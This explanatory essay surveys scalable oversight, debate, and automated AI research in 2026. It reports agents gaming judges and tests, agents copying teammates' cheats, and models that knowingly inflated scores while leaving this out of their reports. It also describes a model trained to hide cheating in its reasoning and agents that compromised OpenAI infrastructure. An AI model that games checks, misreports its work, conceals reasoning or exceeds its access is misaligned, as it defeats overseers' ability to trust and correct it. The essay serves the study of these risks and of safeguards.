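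Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. A single criticism worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals, which suggests that the simpler method may be enough. Before relying on it, an institute could try it with its own staff as judges, using questions whose answers it already knows.

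### Training against a judge who can be fooled

Those experiments used models already trained for other purposes. In the original proposal, the model learns from the judge's verdicts, which gives it many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. When a model raises its score without doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, with another model as the only judge and no debate. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution used the right method but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

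Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. (RLAIF is training by reward in which an AI supplies the scores.) They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. One copy solved the problem, another attacked the solution, and the judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on correct answers.

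The critic made a more useful difference later in training. Without it, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell, while with it, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers with an answer key can stop training before accuracy falls, but an institute training an oracle on open questions has no key and would not know when to stop.

The critic could also cheat by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer arguments. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to cap the attacks at 150 words, which left too little room for criticisms that needed more explanation. They think training by debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this one. They discovered the judge's bias because they could compare its verdicts with the correct answers.

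### How success changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between overseer and AI in Elo points, the chess rating units in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive the other, and estimated how the results depend on each side's general ability.

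They then estimated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher, using a chain of increasingly strong models in between. The estimate was 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company, 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code, 13.5% for a game about identifying a hidden killer, and 51.7% for debate. A debate judge chooses between two sides and would be right half the time by guessing, so debate adds less than two percentage points at this gap. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

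Chains of overseers are attractive because each model supervises one only slightly stronger than itself, but the whole chain fails if oversight fails at any step. Engels and colleagues found that when the game favours the overseer, a chain often works better than having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly. Direct supervision is best when the game favours the model being overseen.

More hopefully, they also found that on most of the question sets they used for debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Wang's results similarly suggest that the judge's quality matters a great deal, since better judges were fooled less deeply. However, the experiment was too small to separate this effect from that of the size of the gap. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra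 round of debate made up for this.

A gap in ability between the critic and the judge can even help, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has nothing to add. In one of the successful combinations that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%. But the judge must be able to check the objection that the critic raises. A chemist can confirm that a calculation used the wrong molecular weight even if she could never have designed the molecule. She can't do much with an objection that depends on a theory she would need ten years to learn, and a more capable oracle will probably rely on more such theories.

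### Overseers that nobody has checked

Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original proposal, later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and then co-founded a research nonprofit called Resolution. In 2026 he described the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligent AI as a mixture of training models to have good character, using AIs to supervise other AIs, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he also thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a sharp change once models are better than the people who correct them.

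Irving gave an example from DeepMind, where his team had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things. The model learned this fairly well, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The team could see the problem and fix it. People might not notice a similar failure in a system whose work they can't judge, and a serious failure might be impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to slow AI development now, while researchers find out which methods can be trusted.

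The debate experiments have the limitation he describes. Researchers could measure debate raising accuracy to 57.6% or 88% only because they already knew the right answers. Nobody can run the same test on questions that no person can answer, so confidence in debate on such questions has to come from theory or from extrapolating a trend.

Companies also have little choice about using AI judges, since an oracle may produce more research than people have time to read. Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research warned that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, even in safety tests, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify this oversight. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 became a less accurate judge after hearing a debate. A company using such a judge would get more verdicts, but the debates would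 make them less accurate. The company would discover this only by testing the judge on questions with known answers.

### When a correct answer leaves people worse off

A more knowledgeable oracle would not always help people, even if they could rely on every answer. Mattsson and colleagues proved theorems about people with limited knowledge or computing power who receive advice from a much stronger AI. The theorems assume that people trust the advice, so they address who benefits from it but not how anyone could check it.

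In one example, a defender, say a hospital group protecting its computers, is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. With no oracle, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the hospitals with a payoff of 2. Now suppose an oracle publishes proof of the state of their defences whenever that would help them. If the defences are strong, it publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and the hospitals get 3. If they are weak, it publishes nothing. The attacker knows how the oracle behaves, so he takes the silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the hospitals with −10. Their average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the oracle never says anything false and always tries to help.

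The hospitals could avoid this loss by forbidding the oracle ever to comment on their defences, because nobody could then learn anything from its silence. They would have to make that rule before they knew the answer, and keep to it even when publishing good news would protect them.

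## What AI research groups do when people only set the problem

People who use debate still supervise one question at a time. In several trials in 2026, people chose only a topic and a budget, and AI agents did the rest, including most of the checking. *A Society of AI Scientists* describes the largest trial, in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, mostly about small language models. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the preprint to November 19 and credits it to Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors.

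*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes laboratories whose human operators supplied hardware, money and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the AI agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, talked in 229 chat rooms they created, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. All the experiments ran on computers, so anyone could check a result by running the code again. A cancer institute could check a statistical analysis this way, but not a test on mice.

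### Reading the paper and running the code

The agents often corrected themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or amended claims before publication, 32 times in all. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were evidently willing to publish disappointing results.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each paper. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When the credit ran out and the referees stopped, the agent acting as editor read the code behind three waiting papers instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less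 than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that test answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that could have been due to chance.

The text-only referees did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. The agent editor wrote that the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If an objection counts as a rejection, they were right about 17 of 32 drafts, barely better than chance.

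Their criticisms were still useful for suggesting what to test. A guest editor wrote and ran programs to test 276 of them on the papers' data. The major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. This fits the debate experiments, in which a critic helped most when the judge tested its objections instead of repeating them.

The agents were least reliable when interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A trial with ten patients in each group would usually fail to detect the effect of a drug that raised one-year survival from 40% to 60%, so a failure to find an effect may show only that the trial was too small. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from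 an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Careful work with few new ideas

To compare the agents with people, the researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 agent papers and 202 human preprints from the same months, with the authors' names hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for matching their claims to their evidence. People scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 for significance. I wouldn't put much weight on these ratings. The two judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups the study tested failed a simple check using papers with scrambled words. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

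The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Maier reports that 20% of the agents' 125 main studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, test, measure or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers.

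Part of this gap comes from selection, since conferences reject most submissions and prefer new methods. If a conference accepted a quarter of the agents' 125 studies, or 31, it could include all 25 that introduced something new, raising their share to about 80%. But only about 14 studies beat the strongest existing method, so their share could not rise above about 45%. Selection could therefore explain most of the gap in novelty but not the gap in solving problems. Where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or test that others could use.

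Sharing results may have narrowed the agents' choices. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Ideas from a single model can also be repetitive. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models that reason before answering proposed a wider range of ideas than those that don't, but no model suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, which makes them imperfect judges of novelty.

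### ScientistTwo's 86 successes

A system from Google beats existing methods much more often. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it the problems and code from 107 recent machine-learning papers. Its agents look for weaknesses in the best human method, propose improvements and test them on a small sample. They run the promising ones in full, remove components one at a time to see which matter, write a paper, and run further experiments to answer an AI reviewer's objections. This takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765 on average. The system beat the human method on 86 of the 107 problems.

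The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains pulled up the average. In one typical success, a new forecasting method reduced the average squared error from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%, but it did slightly worse on electricity data.

Nam and colleagues also audited the papers, checking whether rerunning the code gave the reported scores, whether the code obeyed the rules of the task, whether the references existed, and whether the code did what the paper described. In an early version, all 50 papers had reproducible scores, but one broke the rules and 11 described a method that differed from the code. Nineteen of 1,840 references failed the check for invented citations. The team then added agents to discard rule-breaking solutions, correct the references and rewrite inaccurate descriptions, after which all 49 remaining papers passed. Like the agent editor's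 inspection, this audit compares claims with code, so it catches faults that a reader of the paper would miss.

A paper could pass all four checks and still report a lucky result. If an agent tries 20 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of beating the human method by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Rerunning the winning code with the same random settings would give the same score. ScientistTwo reduces this risk by testing each idea on several datasets, but testing on data that played no part in choosing the idea would be a stronger check.

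A system can also beat a benchmark without a substantial idea. On four of the problems, a rival system called AutoSOTA gained an average of 7.2%, compared with ScientistTwo's 3.8%, but Nam and colleagues found that AutoSOTA had only edited a few lines of settings. ScientistTwo did better on a set of 33 problems, with a gain of 13.9% compared with AutoSOTA's 8.5%.

The quality of the papers is harder to judge. ScientistTwo revises its drafts to satisfy one AI reviewer, and a second round of revision raised the number that this reviewer accepted from 39 of 49 to 46. Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revisions, accepted 36 after the first round and 34 after the second. The second round therefore seems to have tailored the papers to ScientistTwo's own reviewer more than it improved them. Nine human reviewers provided better evidence. They read 33 of the papers and rated them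 about equal to human papers overall, but slightly worse in the soundness of their methods.

### Open questions and a method the models had not seen

ScientistTwo started each project with working code and a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, without code or a score. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus additional computing. They did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The unpublished papers' original authors gave the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

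The main problem was judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other, looking for a way to detect when a model's data had changed, tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no method of the kind it wanted could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

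AI reviewers had already pointed out most of the faults that the human graders found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They gave too much weight to Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. The same reviewer accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation".

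Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which could have biased them against the agents, given what Evans found. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and a second run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the code for ScientistTwo, so the contrast probably has more to do with the tasks and scaffolds than with the model. An agent can improve a score by trial and error, but an open question requires it to decide what would count as an answer.

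Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested an intermediate case in which models had a score to improve but no obvious way to improve it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

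Both models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reconstructing the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but it didn't acknowledge the source in its report.

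A broader test also produced few papers that people could trust without checking. *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 open problems from ten scientists in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, reports that nine agents wrote 135 papers on these problems. Only 21 passed the checks on research integrity, such as whether the reported values matched the recorded outputs, and none also passed the checks on completeness and scientific quality. An AI graded the papers by a strict standard, under which failing any one counted criterion meant failing the whole group of checks.

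Newer models have already replaced most of those in these tests, and the time horizon that METR measures is growing fast, so the weaknesses in judgment may shrink quickly. But better judgment would not necessarily make the reports more honest, because the models in Epoch AI's test already recognized that their reruns were misleading.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

If an institute can't trust one agent's report, it might have several agents check each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

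When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected.

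The agents seem to have taken a cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But the agents could also learn from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why so many copied even rejected cheats.

As with the several oracles in the 2012 plan, agreement between AIs is good evidence only if they reach their answers independently. If two agents each cheat on 7% of problems, independently, both will cheat on about one problem in 200. If the second agent first sees the first one's accepted cheat and copies it 94% of the time, both will cheat on about one in 15. An institute that counted their agreement as confirmation would be misled 13 times as often. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment did its job well, but it couldn't undo the effect of letting the other agents see the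 cheat.

The institute could keep agents from seeing each other's work until they had finished, and remove rejected work from the shared record. It could also start each problem with fresh agents, much as the 2012 plan reset the oracle after every question. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. But these precautions would stop agents from building on each other's unfinished research.

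Honest behaviour can spread too, as the editor's warning did in the agents' journal. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record contained an accepted cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than GPT-5.5, so one model's good result doesn't show how the company's other models will behave. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often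 it starts in real research.

### Incapable, careless or dishonest

Suppose the cancer institute reads in an agent's paper that a compound slows tumour growth, and the claim is false. The agent may not have known that almost any chemical would slow the growth of the cells it tested. It may have found a small difference and called it an effect without checking whether chance could explain it. Or it may have run the test twenty times, known that its one success was probably luck, and reported only that one. The paper would make the claim in the same words in all three cases.

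The institute would need to respond differently to each. If the agent lacked ability, the institute could have a scientist approve its experimental designs. It could catch careless overstatement by having another agent recalculate the statistics. An agent that deliberately deceived its readers would be much more dangerous, because it might also falsify its designs and calculations, and it would be most likely to do so where nobody could check.

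The 2026 trials provide good evidence of the first two failures. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had time, money and accurate criticism, but still could not find a better approach. The 936 agents often carelessly overstated their findings, treating weak evidence as proof. This was probably not deception, since they published their data and code and some withdrew papers when they found mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no sign that the lead agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught every case.

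Epoch AI's test comes closest to showing deliberate deception. The models knew that the reruns inflated their scores, but their reports barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. I think the reports were knowingly misleading, but nothing suggests that the models had any aim beyond appearing to succeed at the task. Many of Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, especially after seeing a teammate do so, but they did it in code that any reviewer could inspect.

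The lack of evidence for more serious deception is only mildly reassuring. Researchers distinguished the three failures mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, which can leave out the real causes of what a model does. Vaid also cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed cheating. The model kept cheating but learned to write reasoning that concealed it. If an institute trained its agents like this, it could lose its best way to tell a careless agent from a dishonest one.

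It could still catch selective reporting without knowing the motive, if the scaffold recorded every experiment in a log that the agents couldn't change. A reader who saw twenty runs in the log and one in the paper would know to discount the claim. Software would have to make most of these comparisons, because automated systems can write papers so quickly. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes one that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours.

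## AI companies that hand AI research to AI

The papers that these AI research groups wrote mostly led to more papers, but at an AI company, the agents' results go into the next model. If an agent reports that a new mixture of training data works better and the staff agree, the company trains the successor on that mixture, and the successor then does research for the model after it. AI developers call this recursive self-improvement. The term covers everything from a model that writes a data filter to one that designs its own replacement without human help.

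If a research oracle gives a false answer about how to train the next oracle, the error changes the machine that will answer later questions, including questions about whether its training went wrong. A false answer to a cancer institute about a drug may harm patients, but it leaves the oracle unchanged, and later trials may reveal the mistake. Faulty training advice doesn't have to be deliberate. An agent that gives too much weight to confident explanations might choose training data full of them, and its successor would then give them slightly more weight.

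Faults that pass from one model to the next also accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices, and every later generation inherits it. After ten generations, the chance that the current model has such a fault is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A company that discovers the fault late can go back to an older model only if it kept one it trusts and is willing to discard everything it has built since.

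### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by the following September. On September 6, 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision, partly on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend.

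By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the people in OpenAI's research organisation, up from less than one before June. The staff still steered a lot of this work. Agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

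Researchers have also begun to rely on agents instead of each other. Several teams held sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but such sessions are also one way people at a company learn how its systems work.

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI could therefore still stop its systems when it saw a reason to, but outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them about such reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged of other OpenAI agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

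On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist warned in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Developers can reward good behaviour only in the situations that training covers, and more capable models increasingly work outside those situations. In an incident this summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training.

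No theory predicts how a model will behave in new situations, so developers have to watch what it does. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

Pachocki still wants to build the automated researcher. He believes a company can stay at the frontier only by automating its research, and he hopes to direct much of that research towards alignment while laboratories coordinate to slow down. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

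### Agents that study how to train a stronger model

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker and often wrong. People would face a larger version of this problem with a research oracle. In the test, the teacher was a small language model that judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents had to find a way to train a model about eight times larger on these judgments without teaching it the mistakes.

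The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

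The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents started with working code for those methods and were free to invent others. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which let them keep lucky results. But these advantages probably don't explain such a large difference, and some of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

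People also helped by giving each agent a different broad direction to start with. The group then improved faster and finished with a higher score than when all nine agents chose for themselves. Without directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches. But in earlier trials, agents that had to follow a detailed, fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work.

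The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem that the researchers hadn't predicted. In a mathematics version of the task, the most common answer to each question was often right, so an agent could choose it and ignore the teacher. In a coding version, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. When Wen and colleagues blocked the tricks they knew about, the agents found new ones.

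The methods didn't always work in new settings. The best one succeeded on both mathematics and coding, but another that had done well on chatbot replies failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't apply it well.

Trying a method on a real model filters out ideas that only exploited some quirk of the original test, but it wouldn't catch a method that works and also does harm. If the agents had found one that gained ten points but made the model slightly more likely to flatter its users, that method would have passed easily.

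### More research than people can read

Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. People can manage this for a few methods, but automated systems can produce far more.

The system that Pal and Mueller studied wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, running continuously for a little over 17 days. If an expert needs eight hours to review each paper carefully, reviewing them all takes 1,328 hours, more than three times as long as the system took to write them. At 40 hours a week, one reviewer would need 33 weeks, so a company would need 13 or 14 full-time reviewers to keep up with this one system.

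Pal and Mueller designed visual tools to help people decide which papers to send to experts. They tested the tools on 103 of the papers, together with scores and comments from an automated reviewer. Such tools make the job feasible, since a person who reads the most important tenth of the papers needs only about 133 hours. But if people choose by the automated reviewer's scores, an AI largely determines which AI-written papers they read.

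In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) calculates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would together write about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day. That is roughly 10,000 times as much as a thousand people could read, since reading full time at 250 words a minute they would get through about 10<sup>8</sup> words a day. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, which increases about 3.3-fold a year, after four years they would write about a million times as much as the same thousand people could read. Real agents might run more slowly and spend much of their time waiting for experiments, but even if their initial output were a hundredth of Lermen's figure, the thousand people could read only about 1% of it.

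He concludes that people would have to rely on summaries by other AI models. At his ratio, 10,000 pages of research become one page. That is enough space to report that an experiment worked and roughly why, but nearly everything else has to be left out. The summariser might omit a strange result because it seemed unimportant, or deliberately hide it because it was important. The reader could ask for the full record of any experiment but would have to know which one to ask about. A second AI, rewarded for finding omissions as in a debate, could point to the right experiment if it was good enough at spotting them.

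Lermen also expects people to check the work less closely once several rounds of it have turned out to be sound, as researchers have found with other kinds of automation. Their attention would then be lowest after a long run of good results, when the company might be trusting its agents with the most.

### Testing whether people understand what they approve

A company can question its staff to find out whether they understand the work they approved, though this won't reveal what is in the papers nobody reads. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that outside auditors regularly test that understanding, and that work stop when people fail.

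Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of falling attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code submitted by regular contributors nearly tripled. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Multiplying the two changes suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code needed fewer corrections, and companies may review their private code differently. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

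Auditors choose one contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. Hundreds of agents may have worked on it. The people who directed the work and accepted the results must then explain it in a meeting of about ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to produce answers. The auditors give them little notice, so they can't cram, and look for evidence that they understood the work when they approved it.

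The team has to understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and be familiar with the results and their analysis. Nobody has to know everything, but each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it. The team doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because people in the field often can't.

A team that fails must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows that it has filled the gap. A team that never holds the meeting faces the same restrictions. A group that fails repeatedly loses the right to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions usually stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid managers from punishing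 individuals for a failed audit, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of the contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these. If they don't understand 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. But audits, like random checks of an oracle's answers, would probably miss a single contribution that hides a fault.

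No AI company has tried the method, so the grading standards are untested. Few people are qualified to audit, and they might hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Companies in a race would be tempted to weaken the audits. Someone might also object that AI reviewers could do the job better than people. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate by itself.

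I think the larger gap is the exemption for the model's internal workings. The exemption is reasonable, since a standard nobody could meet would be useless, but an inherited fault may well be in those workings. A team could explain every step of a new training method and still not know that it makes the next model slightly less honest.

### Whether agents should do the safety research

The main argument for delegation is that there are too few human researchers. Wen and colleagues have many more promising directions than people to pursue them, and the time researchers spend on well-defined problems leaves less for the vaguer ones that most need human judgment. Companies can start with small tasks whose results a program can score, withhold some test data from the agents, and gradually give them more responsibility. Agents can also record every failed attempt, whereas human researchers seldom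 publish theirs.

Pachocki adds that alignment and general AI research have usually advanced together. Training with human feedback, for instance, helped produce the first useful assistants. He doubts that people without help from more powerful AI will soon develop a good theory of how models behave in new situations. If companies automate the rest of their research, safety research done only by people is likely to fall behind.

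Lermen replies that safety research may fall behind even if companies automate both it and capabilities research. A program can score whether a model writes better code, but researchers have no comparable score for whether it is honest, or whether it would accept correction in a situation nobody has tested. Suppose people working alone would need five years to build a dangerous system and five years to learn how to control it. If agents make capabilities research ten times faster and safety research three times faster, the dangerous system would arrive after six months, but learning to control it would take twenty.

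Using AI to supervise this work is also circular, because supervision requires an AI that people can trust, and the purpose of the research is to produce one. Lermen worries that a failure might be permanent. Today a company can retrain a faulty model or return to an older one, but a misaligned system far more capable than its developers might be able to prevent that.

Wen and colleagues hope agents will find a general solution to the problem of weak teachers, which people could then use to supervise research that no program can grade. But, as with debate, it would be hard to know whether the solution worked on such research, since the researchers could measure the 0.97 only because they had the correct labels.

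The case for delegation is therefore strong for problems like the one in Anthropic's experiment, but weaker for problems that are more important and harder to score. A company could let agents propose and test ideas freely on small models, and require its staff to understand an idea before using it to train a successor. This would guard against passing faults on to the successor, but the company could then improve its models only as fast as its staff could understand the ideas.

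### Attempts to slow the loop

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune reported that the signatories included Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that automated research might accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace, but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

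The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had similarly said in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which laboratory was in front (quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*).

In November, Anthropic nevertheless took some measures on its own. Amodei (2026) presented them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps towards rules he wants governments to impose on every company. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days as a general rule, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

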